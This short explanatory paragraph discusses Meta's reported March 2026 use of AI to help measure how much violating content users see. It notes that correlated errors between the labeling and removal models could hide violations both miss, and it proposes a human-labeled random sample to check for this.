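Meta keeps people in charge of measuring performance, but in March 2026 it said it had started using AI to help measure how much violating content users see. If the model that labels the audit samples is similar to the one that removes posts, the two may make the same mistakes, and the audit won't count the violations that both miss. A random sample labeled only by people would show how often this happens.
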